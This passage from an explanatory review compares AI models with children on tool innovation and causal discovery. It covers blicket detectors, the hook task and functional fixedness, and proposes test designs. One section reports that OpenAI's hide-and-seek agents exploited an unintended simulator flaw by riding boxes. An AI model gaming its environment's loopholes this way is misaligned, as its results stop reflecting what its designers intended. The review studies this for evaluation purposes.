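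In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave the task to 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An automatic scorer rated originality, and the researchers compared the models' results with those of 151 people. Every model beat the average person, with mean scores ranging from the 66th percentile for Gemini Pro to the 78th for GPT-4o. Only 3 of 1,061 results (0.28%) reached the top tenth of the human range.

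That last figure may understate the models' best ideas. The researchers asked for 100 uses at a time, so each of the 1,061 results is probably the score for a whole list, and one brilliant idea has little effect on the average of 100.

The same model could also do much better or worse on different runs. Its best result was typically about 25 percentile points above its worst.

A high score doesn't establish tool innovation, because the ideas don't have to work. In their main condition, Haase and colleagues told the models that ideas "don't have to be practical or realistic". When they used another prompt to ask for practical and feasible uses, the average fell from about the 71st percentile to the 63rd, because the scorer rated only originality.

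The task also has no goal. Someone can list "doorstop" as a use for a brick without having to notice that a door is slamming and that the brick is heavy enough to hold it. Many such uses are well known, and the researchers suspect that the task is common in training data. A tester could make the task more informative by asking which of the listed uses would solve a particular problem, and then trying them.

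### Does guided reasoning produce better solutions?

Qian and colleagues ran a pilot study for CreativityBench on 100 MacGyver problems. They prompted GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, in two ways. In the direct prompt, they asked for a feasible solution. In the guided prompt, they told the model to list the tools, identify their useful parts, infer the parts' properties and possible uses, and check each step of the plan against the constraints. GPT-5.2, which had a reference solution, rated the answers from 1 to 5.

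Feasibility averaged 3.44 with the direct prompt and 3.52 with the guided one, and correct use of physical properties averaged 3.44 and 3.54. When GPT-5.2 compared the two answers to each problem directly, the guided answers did worse on creativity. The researchers concluded that models lack flexible knowledge of what objects can do, and that a set reasoning procedure can't make up for this.

The study is too small to support that conclusion. If the difference between the two ratings varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error over 100 problems would be 1/√100 = 0.1, which is more than the 0.08 gain in feasibility. The model may also have considered parts and properties without being told to. The study does suggest that these instructions made little difference to this model's solutions, as rated by one judge.

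When Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison with pictures of the scenes, the guided prompt improved creativity instead of reducing it, and correctness barely changed. The effect on creativity may depend on the format, or it may be noise.

Tian and colleagues had found somewhat larger effects with GPT-4 on 180 solvable problems. When the model first listed what each object could do, the share of infeasible solutions fell by 4.3 percentage points. When it wrote a solution and then checked and revised each step, the share fell by 9.7 points. Revising didn't help Claude 2 or a smaller Llama 2 model, so a prompt that helps one model may not help another.

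### A scoring sheet

The pilot's judge rated six qualities on five-point scales, but the instructions described scores of 2 and 4 only as "in between". A tester can manage with four questions, each scored 2 for yes, 1 for partly or doubtful, and 0 for no.

The example below is the candle problem, which Tian and colleagues used to instruct their raters. The solver has a candle, a sturdy paper box without a top, thumbtacks and matches, and must fix the candle to a wall so that wax doesn't drip onto the table below. In the answer to be scored, the solver melts some of the wax, uses it to stick the candle to the wall, holds the candle until the wax cools, and puts the box on the table underneath.

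| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached: if every step worked as written, would the problem be solved? | 2 | The candle would be on the wall, and the box would catch the wax. |
| Physically possible: could a person safely carry out every step? | 1 | Wax is a weak glue and may not hold the candle's weight. The flame would also be close to the wall. |
| Constraints kept: does the answer use only what is available and obey every condition? | 2 | It uses only the candle, the matches and the box. |
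| Unusual use: does an object do something outside its normal job that helps to reach the goal? | 1 | Wax serves as glue, but this is a familiar trick. The box just holds something, as boxes do. |

Raters answer the first question as if the steps work, so an impossible step lowers the score only on the second. An odd use that contributes nothing earns no credit on the fourth. Raters should give a 2 on that question only if they searched for the use and didn't find it.

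The guide for the MacGyver raters calls this answer feasible but inefficient, because pinning the box to the wall as a shelf would support the candle and catch the wax. The sheet instead records a doubt about the glue, which a tester can resolve by trying it with a candle and a wall.

Testers shouldn't add up the four scores, because a highly original but physically impossible plan would total 6 out of 8, the same as the candle answer. A better rule is to count an answer as tool innovation only if it scores 2 on each of the first three questions and at least 1 on the fourth. Under that rule, the candle answer fails unless someone shows that the wax holds and the flame is safe. Two people should score each answer separately, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

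## Testing whether a model can discover a property by acting

Neither the written tests nor the escape games require the solver to discover a property of an object that it could not have known beforehand. A person who sticks a candle to a wall with melted wax already knows that wax hardens as it cools, and someone who draws a circle with a teapot already knows that its base is round. The written tests reward putting such knowledge to a new use, and some of them supply the knowledge in a description. Objects in the escape games also behave as anyone would expect, so soap is slippery and chalk makes powder.

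Outside a test, people often have to find out for themselves whether an object has the property they need. A camper without a mallet may not know whether a particular stone will crack when it hits a tent peg, and the quickest way to find out is to try it. To test whether a solver can discover a property by acting, a tester has to let the solver act and see the result, and choose a property that the solver could not have read about.

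### The blicket detector

Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since 2000 with the blicket detector, a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. The word is made up and a block's appearance doesn't show whether it is a blicket, so the only way to find the blickets is to put blocks on the machine.

The machine follows one of two rules. Under the single-block (disjunctive) rule, one blicket is enough to switch it on. Under the combination (conjunctive) rule, it needs at least two blickets at once. A belief about which kind of rule such machines follow is an overhypothesis. It is useful because it still applies to a new machine with new blocks.

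The combination rule takes some care to establish. With three blocks, A, B and C, there are 11 possibilities: seven sets of blickets under the single-block rule and four under the combination rule. Researchers measure what a test reveals in bits:

information gained = log₂(possibilities before / possibilities after)

Suppose that A and B together light the machine. Eight of the 11 possibilities would produce this result, so the solver has gained only log₂(11/8), or about 0.46 bits. If A alone then does nothing, four possibilities remain, and if B alone also does nothing, two remain. In both, the machine follows the combination rule, but C is a blicket in only one. The solver can tell which is true by putting A and C on the machine together, because it will light only if C is a blicket.

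In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), 85 children aged 4 and 5 explored a machine like this on a screen. They first watched a video of two other machines. For some children, the video made clear that each machine followed a different one of the two rules, and 71% of them then ran enough tests to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the children whose video was ambiguous. The children ran about 12 tests on average under either rule. They were more likely to call a block a blicket if it was one, but they made mistakes.

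An ideal program needed about four tests. The children were less efficient partly because they considered more possibilities. About two-thirds of them tried the same blocks in a different order, and some tested the machine with nothing on it. These tests were unnecessary for this machine, but they would have been essential for one where the order mattered.

A companion study, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022), gave two language models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, a written record of the tests, so the models didn't have to explore. When the examples covered both rules, the models nearly always named the right rule, but GPT-3 also wrongly called many blocks blickets, including some that belonged to other machines. Both models struggled when the examples were ambiguous. The paper lists a single answer for each condition, so this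 is weak evidence even about those models. Yiu and colleagues still used this line of research, alongside their tool test, to argue that language models have trouble discovering new causal structure.

Kosoy and colleagues also trained reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. After as many as 3 million steps, these agents mastered the machines used in training but did badly on new ones. The researchers note that there were only a few possible machines, perhaps too few for an agent to learn anything more general.

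### Newer models choose their own tests

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the detector into a text game in which the model chooses what to put on the machine. Models did worse with eight blocks than with four, and worse under the combination rule than under the single-block rule. A program that always chose the most informative test solved every game under both rules. When the researchers gave the models that program's record of tests, all the models improved under the combination rule, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. Most of the models therefore had trouble both choosing tests and drawing conclusions from them. Adults also tend to assume the single-block rule when the evidence is ambiguous, and the researchers suggest that the models learned this bias from text written by adults.

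A year later, a stronger model largely overcame the problem. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six models four objects. They replaced "blicket" with a new word, "nexiom", in case solvers knew the old experiments. The table shows how often each solver identified both the rule and the exact set of nexioms.

| | Single-block rule | Combination rule |
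|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on the combination rule, and in the games it solved it used slightly fewer tests (about 10, compared with 11). Its lead is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because the 24 games were six arrangements played four times each at temperature 0. Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the best human explorers on this rule, but they define the best explorers as the people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

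In the same study, success depended on who chose the tests. Under the combination rule, 69% of the adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched a record of someone else's. A third group proposed tests but then saw the results of another person's tests, and only 12% of them succeeded. A solver's score can therefore drop if the results it sees don't come from the tests it proposed.

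Many models also choose tests that are likely to confirm what they already think. Suppose a hidden rule covers sets of three numbers, and 2, 4, 6 fits it. A solver who guesses "even numbers going up" learns little from finding that 8, 10, 12 fits, because that set fits "any numbers going up" too. Trying 1, 2, 3 would help more, because it fits only the second rule. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models puzzles of this kind and found that models that tested against their own guesses more often tended to succeed more often. Among the models that reasoned before answering, instructions to consider opposites or alternatives raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Models trained to behave this way without the instructions also improved on the blicket test. A tester can look for the same weakness with tools by checking whether the solver ever tries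 an object that it expects to fail.

Finally, properties can change, as when glue sets. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), Alderete, Benthall and colleagues changed the detector's rule partway through a game to see whether agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would notice. Their company's software helped, but it included a monitor that looked for a broken rule and then told the model that the rule appeared to have changed, which gave away much of what the model was supposed to discover. A tester could use the same rule change without the monitor.

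### Trial and error with simulated tools

A blicket is only a kind of switch. *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) introduced the Virtual Tools game, in which an object's shape and position also matter. The player sees a two-dimensional scene and has to get a red object into a green area by placing one of three unfamiliar shapes in the scene. The simulated physics then starts, and the shape might tip a container, prop up a seesaw or launch a ball. If the attempt fails, the scene resets and the player tries again.

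The researchers tested 94 people on levels from a set of 20. On average, people solved 81% of the levels they played and made 4.5 attempts per level. About two-thirds of them failed to solve the hardest level.

To explain how people learn so quickly, Allen and colleagues built a model called "Sample, Simulate, Update". It first picks a tool and a position near an object that can move. It then simulates the attempt four times, with some random error in the collisions, and scores the average result:

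score = 1 − (closest distance to the goal with the tool / closest distance without it)

If a ball would pass 40 units from the goal by itself and 10 units from it with the tool, the score is 0.75. If the score is high enough, the model makes the attempt for real. If none of five ideas scores high enough, it tries the best of them. It then favours ideas similar to those that worked well, whether in simulation or for real.

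This model needed 4.2 attempts per level, close to the human average, and the levels that were hard for people were mostly hard for it too. Removing any one of its three parts made it match people less well on the original levels. A deep reinforcement learning agent trained on 4,500 other levels solved the test levels at a rate barely above chance.

But the players may not have discovered any new properties. The researchers built a version of the model that learned the objects' density, friction and bounciness from its observations. It matched people's results about as well as a version that learned nothing from its attempts, so the comparison gave no evidence that people were learning these properties. Players already knew roughly how objects fall and collide, and only needed to find a good use for a shape. A tester could turn the game into a test of discovery by making one shape much heavier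 than it looks.

### Tool use in hide-and-seek

Simulated agents at OpenAI discovered a property that their makers had overlooked. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained the agents to play hide-and-seek in an area with movable boxes and ramps. The agents earned rewards only for staying hidden or for seeing the other team, not for touching objects.

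After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps away. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent move itself without touching the ground, and any box it was holding moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too.

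Riding a box counts as tool innovation by most standards, since nobody had shown the agents how to do it or intended it to be possible. But the agents needed hundreds of millions of games to discover it, whereas people solve a Virtual Tools level in a handful of attempts. The agents' skills also transferred poorly. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks, and on three the agents learned somewhat faster than agents with other training or none. On a task that involved building a shelter, which they had done millions of times, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch. A report of a discovery should therefore include the number of attempts it took and a test of whether the solver can use the discovery elsewhere.

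### Language models in the Animal-AI environment

Animal-AI is a simulated arena with tasks based on experiments with animals. The player moves around it looking for green and yellow balls. In some tasks on level 5, the player has to push a block to knock a ball off a ledge. On level 10, the causal-reasoning level, the player needs a suitable tool to reach the ball.

In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 of these tasks, four from each level, and compared them with 59 children aged 6 to 10. The children did better overall. The models completed some of the simplest tasks, succeeded only occasionally on level 5, and did very badly on level 10. Many children also struggled with these two levels, since the middle half of the children's scores extended down to the models' scores.

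The low scores on the tool levels don't show that the models failed to understand tools, because a model that can't steer reliably towards a ball in plain view will fail on level 10 whatever it knows about tools. Each model had to write a short script, such as "turn 30 degrees" or "go forward 10 steps", and saw a single new picture when the script had finished, whereas the children could adjust their movements continuously. Mecattaf and colleagues report that models often lined up almost correctly with a ball and then missed it. The models were instructed not to turn by less than 25 degrees, which may have contributed to these misses.

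Success wouldn't have shown discovery either, because the instructions told the models that grey blocks were heavy but could be pushed. A better version would withhold this information and pair each tool task with one that needs the same movements but no tool. It should also vary the layout, as *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) does in a similar environment, where an agent with four jointed legs has to push over a plank to cross a trench. The program generates the scene at random, and harder settings add walls that the agent could mistake for the plank.

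### Robots that improvise tools

RoboTool, which Xu, Huang and colleagues described in *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (2023), uses GPT-4 to turn a written description of a scene into code for a robot. The researchers ran the code in simulation and on physical robots. In one task, a four-legged robot used a surfboard as a bridge between two sofas. This is more convincing than a written answer because the surfboard had to hold the robot's weight. But the model worked from a description of the objects, so it was recombining known properties.

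VLMgineer, a system that Gao, Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, designs new tools instead of choosing from those available. A multimodal model proposes a shape and a way of moving it, a simulator tests them, and the model revises the best designs. The system can therefore discover that a shape works better than expected. But this result may not hold outside the simulator, since the hide-and-seek agents showed that a simulator may allow things that are impossible in the real world. Someone has to build the tool and try it before counting the design as a success.

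### Learning unfamiliar rules in ARC-AGI-3

Models have recently become much better at learning by interaction. ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes with no instructions, so the player has to act to work out what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

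Remembering what familiar objects are for helps little in these puzzles, so the results refute any general claim that AI models can't learn how an unfamiliar system works by acting on it. They also show that the earlier failures on the blicket detector and in Animal-AI are a poor guide to current models.

The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores shows that the same model can look much weaker in one setup than in another. The scores are also less direct evidence about tools, because the puzzles follow exact rules that give the same result every time, whereas a ruler may cut one cucumber and bend on the next. To find out whether a model can discover a physical property and then use it, a tester needs a task that requires both.

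### A design for a hidden-property test

The following design combines the blicket detector's hidden properties with a goal that needs a tool. It runs as a text game or a simple simulation.

The solver has four strips of material with invented names: tavel, drusk, pommet and shirl. People normally use them to tie up parcels. All four are limp, but one stiffens after one of four treatments (wetting, warming, stretching or rubbing), and another turns sticky after one of these treatments. The program picks the strips and treatments at random at the start of each run, so a model can't infer the answer from the names or its training data. The instructions say that treatments may change a strip, but not how.

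The solver gets six trials. In each one, it chooses any of the strips and any of the treatments, and the program reports whether anything stiffened and whether anything turned sticky, but not which strip changed. The strips then return to normal. There are 16 possible pairs of strip and treatment for stiffness. A yes-or-no result can at best halve the possibilities, and log₂ 16 = 4, so a solver needs at least four trials to be sure of the answer. Four well-chosen trials are enough to identify the sticky strip too, because each trial tests for both properties, so the solver has two trials to spare.

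The program reveals the goal only after the last trial. In half the runs, the solver has to press a button at the far end of a long, narrow pipe, which needs the stiff strip. In the other half, it has to lift a feather from the bottom of a deep, narrow hole, which needs the sticky one. The usual tools, a rod and a pair of long tweezers, are missing. The solver names one strip and one treatment, so a random guess has a 1/16 (about 6%) chance of being right. A solver that has identified both properties but can't tell which one helps will be right half the time. If there were only one hidden property, it could succeed by naming whatever had changed.

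Three other versions help the tester to interpret a score.

| Version | What the solver receives | What the score tells the tester |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | The goal alone | A score well above 6% means that something in the wording gives the answer away |
| Another solver's trials | A record that is sufficient to identify both properties | Whether the solver can draw the right conclusion from good evidence |
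| Properties stated | A sentence such as "drusk stiffens when wet" for each property | Whether the solver can put a known property to a new use |

If a model does well when it knows the properties but badly in the full test, it has trouble with discovery. The record of its trials can show why. If the results left four possibilities open, even a perfect reasoner would have had only a one in four chance of answering correctly. In that case the model chose its trials badly, perhaps by settling on an early idea, as models did in CreativityBench. If the results left only one possibility and the model still answered wrongly, it misread the evidence or didn't see how to use it.

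The tester can make the test harder by requiring two treatments at once, like the detector's combination rule, or by changing the effective treatment halfway through. Both changes require more trials, so the tester should work out the new minimum before setting the limit. For a physical version, the tester can use identical-looking blocks with magnets hidden in some of them.

Publishing the design would do little harm, because the program makes a new random choice for every run. A model may have learned from similar puzzles how to divide the possibilities efficiently, but it would still have to run the trials to find out which strip stiffens.

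## Comparing models with children

If a model names the right strip and treatment in 60% of its runs of the hidden-property test, whether that is a good score depends on how hard the test is for people. Researchers have often chosen children for the comparison. Cutting (2024), in *Why do children lack flexibility when making tools?*, gives the main reason, which is that children have less experience of the world than adults. If a five-year-old can solve a problem, solving it doesn't require decades of practice or a large amount of text, so a model that fails it with the same materials lacks something that a few years of ordinary life can supply.

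The reverse inference is weaker because when a model beats children, the answer may have been in its training data. Beating children is also not always easy. *Where innovations flourish* cites experiments in which five-year-olds did better than older children and adults at considering unusual causes or uses of objects.

### Choosing a hook and making one

How well children do also depends on whether they have to choose a tool or make one. The hook task, in which a child has to get a small bucket out of a narrow tube, has a version for each. In *Making tools isn't child's play* (Beck, Apperly and colleagues, 2011), children aged 4 to 7 chose between a straight pipe cleaner and a ready-made hook, and 80% chose the hook, according to *After a decade of tool innovation, what comes next?* (Rawlings, 2022). Other children received only a straight pipe cleaner, and fewer than a tenth of those under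 5 made a hook. Cutting reports that just over half succeeded at age 8 and 80% at age 10.

An adult bent a pipe cleaner into a hook in front of the children who had failed, but didn't put it in the tube. At least 80% of these children then made their own hook and got the bucket out, so clumsiness doesn't explain their earlier failures.

Success rates also vary with the rules of the test. *Can object exploration or explanation-generation facilitate innovative problem-solving?* (Neilson, Cutting and Tecwyn, 2026) allowed five minutes instead of the usual one, and 48.2% of its 83 children succeeded. *It's not who you know* (Rawlings, Flynn and Kendal, 2026) allowed three minutes, and 82% of its 256 children, aged 7 to 11, got the bucket out. But 60 of them dragged it up with an unbent pipe cleaner. If only a bent hook counts, the success rate was 55%. Dragging may be a new use for a pipe cleaner,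 but it isn't toolmaking, so a tester should record the method as well as the result.

Researchers have tested several explanations for why children find it hard to make a hook. Having children wind pipe cleaners round a pen beforehand didn't help, so they seem to know already that pipe cleaners bend. According to the University of Birmingham, extra thinking time and prompts to try something else didn't help either. Neilson and colleagues gave some children a minute to explore the materials and asked others to explain how they might use them, but neither group did significantly better than children who had spent the minute tidying up. *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking* reports no link between innovation and either the ability to list many ideas or executive functions, the mental skills people use to hold back a wrong action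 or switch plans. Rawlings warns that that study's sample was small.

Seeing a hook often helps. Cutting describes an experiment by Karri Neldner, Ilana Mushin and Mark Nielsen in which the pipe cleaner already had a hook at one end, but the other end was curled over and kept it from going into the tube. Among children aged 3 to 5, 45% of those who saw the hook made a working tool, compared with 14% of those who didn't. Children also did better if they had first used a ready-made hook. According to the University of Birmingham, the hardest part may be thinking of the solution.

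Children were less likely to succeed when given a hook that was too big for the tube than when given two straight pipe cleaners. The researcher Cutting suggests they may have expected an adult to hand them something that worked. Their knowledge could also be narrow, since children who had learned to make a hook from a pipe cleaner couldn't make one from wooden dowels for the same tube.

Cutting describes making a hook as an ill-structured problem because the child can see the materials and the goal but has to work out the steps between them. When children choose between tools instead, one of the options already supplies the missing idea. Children therefore innovate when choosing a tool, but before about age 8 they often fail to when they have to make one.

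Some of the children who did well on the object-choice test might therefore have failed to make a tool. Comparing a model's object-choice score with children's scores on the hook task would also be misleading, because the model would have had the easier task. To compare toolmaking, a tester should give children and models the raw materials without a list of finished tools. The original hook task is no longer suitable for models, because many published papers describe the solution.

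### Functional fixedness

A solver can also overlook the right object, even in plain view, because it normally has another use. The psychologist Karl Duncker demonstrated this in 1945 with the candle problem, which the MacGyver raters later used for practice. The best solution is to pin the box to the wall as a shelf for the candle. Adults were slower and less likely to think of this when the box was full of tacks than when the tacks lay beside it. Duncker argued that seeing the box used as a container fixed people on that function.

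German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, found that young children have less difficulty with this, even though they are poor at ignoring whatever is in front of them. They asked 60 children to help Bobo, a toy bear, reach a high shelf. A tower of bricks was tall enough only if the child turned a box over and built the tower on top. Half the children first saw the box with the bricks and other objects in it, and half saw it empty.

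| Age | Used the box: full at first | Used the box: empty at first | Average time: full at first | Average time: empty at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 44.5 seconds | 55.8 seconds |
| 6 | 60% | 90% | 113.8 seconds | 50.7 seconds |
| 7 | 40% | 89% | 115.3 seconds | 28.9 seconds |

Among children who used the box, the full box slowed down the six- and seven-year-olds but not the five-year-olds. Each group had only ten children, so the percentages are rough, but German and Defeyter report replicating the result twice, with 100 children in all. Among five-year-olds, 64% used the box when it was full and 65% when it was empty. Among seven-year-olds, the figures were 18% and 89%.

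To test whether the younger children did better only because they knew less about boxes, Defeyter and German (2003), in *Acquiring an understanding of design*, taught children the functions of objects that none of them had seen before. All the children knew what each object was for, but after a demonstration of its function, five-year-olds still found a different use for it much faster than six- and seven-year-olds did. Defeyter and German argue that five-year-olds take an object's function to be whatever someone wants to do with it, whereas by age seven children take it to be what the object is typically used or intended for.

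Younger children do, however, link tools with particular jobs. In *Young children's rapid learning about artifacts*, Casler and Kelemen (2005) showed children aged 2 to 4 two unfamiliar tools with identical ends. An adult used one tool once to switch on a light. When later asked which tool they needed for the light, the two-year-olds chose the one the adult had used 77% of the time and the older children 86%. When the job was to crush a cracker, which either tool could do, they chose it only 31% of the time at age 2, 34% at age 3 and 23% at age 4. The children still showed this preference one to three days later.

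This doesn't contradict the result for five-year-olds. Children who avoided the light-switching tool had another tool that worked just as well, while Bobo's helpers had only the box. *One Function One Tool?* treats the two effects as separate, with functional fixedness appearing later, at about age 6. That age is open to question, because Rawlings describes a study in which infants aged 12 to 18 months had trouble using the handle of a spoon to switch on a light but were more flexible with an unfamiliar tool of the same shape.

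### Results from other cultures

Researchers have run the hook task in more than a dozen countries, and Rawlings reports that young children's success rates are consistently low. Rates were also low among Bushman children in southern Africa, who grow up with fewer ready-made tools. In *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, 32% of 208 French and Serbian children made a working hook unaided, and older children did better.

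The pattern has replicated well, but the exact rates vary. Most studies find success rates of 8% to 20% at ages 4 to 5, though Neilson and colleagues cite one that found 44%. The materials can also lower scores. In a study in the Republic of Congo, children had pipe cleaners for two weeks before the test. Few solved the task, but many had bent the pipe cleaners into necklaces and bracelets. They could reshape the material, so they may not have understood what the experimenter wanted.

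Functional fixedness also occurs outside industrial societies. German and Barrett (2005), in *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture*, tested Shuar people in the Ecuadorian Amazon, who had few manufactured objects and used them in many ways. They too were slower to pick the object they needed if they had first seen its normal function.

### Is the pull of the ruler functional fixedness?

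Picking the ruler instead of the teapot to draw a circle differs from functional fixedness, the term Gjerde and colleagues used for GPT-3.5's errors. In Duncker's experiment, the suitable object's normal use kept people from seeing that it could solve the problem. Here, the solver picks a different object, the ruler, because it is associated with drawing.

Adults' scores suggest that the object-choice test mainly measures something other than functional fixedness. Rawlings cites a study in which about 75% of adults failed the candle problem, yet the adults tested by Yiu and colleagues got nearly all the innovation questions right. If the questions had brought out much functional fixedness, adults should have found them harder. They may bring out little of it because they don't draw attention to the objects' usual uses. Nothing in the compass item, for example, draws attention to making tea.

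A tester can separate the two effects by changing one object at a time. The table shows four versions of the compass item, with the stove as the third option in each. The percentages are invented examples of how often a model might choose the teapot.

| Description of the teapot | With a ruler | With a sock instead of the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| "A teapot that Ana bought on Monday" | 70% | 90% |
| "A teapot that Ana makes tea in" | 66% | 88% |

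Mentioning tea lowers the score by 4 points in one column and 2 in the other, an average of 3. Removing the ruler raises it by 20 points in one row and 22 in the other, an average of 21. The teapot's normal function would hinder this model slightly, and the ruler's association would hinder it much more. The teapot should be empty in every version, because a pot full of hot tea is harder to trace around.

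Even if mentioning tea had a large effect, the cause might differ from that in people. According to *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees*, seeing a tool may automatically bring to mind the action that goes with it, which the person then has to reject. A language model choosing a word has no hand movement to hold back. The word "tea" may simply make the model more likely to connect the teapot with drinks.

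Testing a model with an invented object would avoid some of the associations it learned in training. The tester could describe a "mib" as a rigid object with a round base, and in half the runs add that people use mibs to store buttons. If the model chose the mib for drawing a circle less often in those runs, the stated purpose would be hindering the new use. Defeyter and German's experiment with unfamiliar objects provides the comparison with children.

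### Designing a fair comparison

The most important choice is the children's age. Yiu and colleagues tested children aged 3 to 7, a range that includes the ages at which functional fixedness seems to develop, so their average may hide opposite trends. It would be better to recruit separate groups of five- and seven-year-olds and report each group's score.

Children and models should receive the problem in the same form. In the study by Yiu and colleagues, the children watched animations while the models read text. A tester can read the story aloud to some children and show it in pictures to others, then give a multimodal model the same two versions. This would show how much the pictures help the children and how much they help the model.

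Giving children and models identical materials isn't always fair, though. Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?*, adapted ideas from a children's intelligence test for multimodal models rather than copying its tasks directly, which they judged inappropriate. They let models give instructions such as "pick up the basketball" instead of steering towards the ball step by step, which avoids the trouble models had with steering in Animal-AI. If a tester makes such a change for the model, some of the children should also take the changed version.

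Before the test, the experimenter can check a child's vocabulary by asking them to point to the teapot. Asking what teapots are for should wait until the end, because it could bring on functional fixedness in a seven-year-old. Pflüger, Buttelmann and Elsner (2024) argue in *How children come to (not) detect and apply multiple functions for objects* that the way an adult introduces an object can also make flexible use easier or harder. For a model, the tester can ask the vocabulary questions in a separate conversation.

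Children need to know the words and to have used the objects. Many five-year-olds have never seen anyone use a compass, so the ruler may be no more tempting to them than the stove. They could then choose the teapot without resisting any association, which would make the model look worse by comparison. If the children's answers to the matching question are close to chance, that will show they lack the association. Parents can also say which objects their child has handled.

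Children tire of questions, and they may take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. In Casler and Kelemen's first study, four- and five-year-olds answered eight similar questions about two tools. When the job changed to crushing a cracker, the children chose between the tools at chance, while adults avoided the original tool. In the second study, which asked fewer questions in each session, four-year-olds also avoided the original tool. The second study used different tools, so the number of questions may not fully explain the difference, but a short test is safer.

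One solution is to write 12 items and give each child six, spread over two days. With 80 children in an age group, each item would receive 40 answers. If 80% of those were correct, the standard error for the item would be

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.063

or about 6 percentage points. That is enough to tell an easy item from a hard one, but not to rank items of similar difficulty.

Praise can give away the answer if the experimenter sounds more pleased by some choices than others. When children suggested ideas before the task, Neilson and colleagues answered every idea with "That's a good idea!" and asked whether the children wanted to try anything else. In an object-choice test, a plain "thank you" after each answer would be enough. Children and models also need the same chances to try again. German and Defeyter showed children when an attempt had failed and asked what else Bobo could use, so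 it would be unfair to compare those children with a model that had only one try.

Finally, researchers shouldn't conclude from the results that a model has "the tool innovation of a five-year-old". Seven-year-olds did much worse than five-year-olds when Bobo's box was full and better when it was empty, so the same model could seem to match either age group. It is more informative to compare which items are hard for each group and how its scores change between versions.

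### One item for a five-year-old and a model

The compass item is a poor choice for five-year-olds, so this example uses a spade. Mia wants to bury a toy dinosaur in the soft earth of a flower bed. People normally use a spade, but she doesn't have one. The options are a mug, a packet of seeds and a tea towel.

The mug is the suitable object because its rigid rim can cut into the earth and its hollow body can lift the earth out. The seed packet is the associated object because it belongs in the garden, but its thin paper crumples. The tea towel is the irrelevant object and goes with the mug. Mia is burying a dinosaur rather than planting something because mentioning planting would draw attention to the seeds. Before using the item, the tester should try all three objects in a real flower bed.

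| Step | Five-year-old | Multimodal model |
|---|---|---|
| Check the words | The child points to each object in a picture when the experimenter names it. | The model names each object in the same picture, in a separate conversation. |
| Present the problem | The experimenter reads the story aloud, shows the picture and asks, "Which of these could Mia use to dig the hole?" | The model receives the same words and picture in a new conversation. |
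| Record the choice | The child points, and the experimenter says "thank you" whatever the answer. | The model names one object and receives no feedback. |
| Deal with other answers | If the child says "her hands", the experimenter notes it and repeats the question once. | If the model names something that isn't on the list, the tester repeats the question once. |
| Ask for the method | "How would Mia use it?" | The same question, after the choice. |
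| Ask the matching question | On another day: "Which of these goes best with a spade?" | The same question, in a new conversation. |
| Check for known uses | A parent says whether the child has seen anyone dig with a mug. | The tester searches the internet for descriptions of digging with a mug. |

The order of the objects should vary for both children and models. The experimenter can wait until the child has made all of that day's choices before asking how Mia would use the object, so that the extra question doesn't affect later items.

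The answer to that question can change how we interpret a mistake. A child who picks the seeds and says that Mia could grow a flower has changed the goal, while one who says she could scoop with the packet has kept the goal but misjudged what the paper can do. If a model says it picked the seeds because they are "for gardening", association is the more likely cause, although the stated reason may not be the real one.

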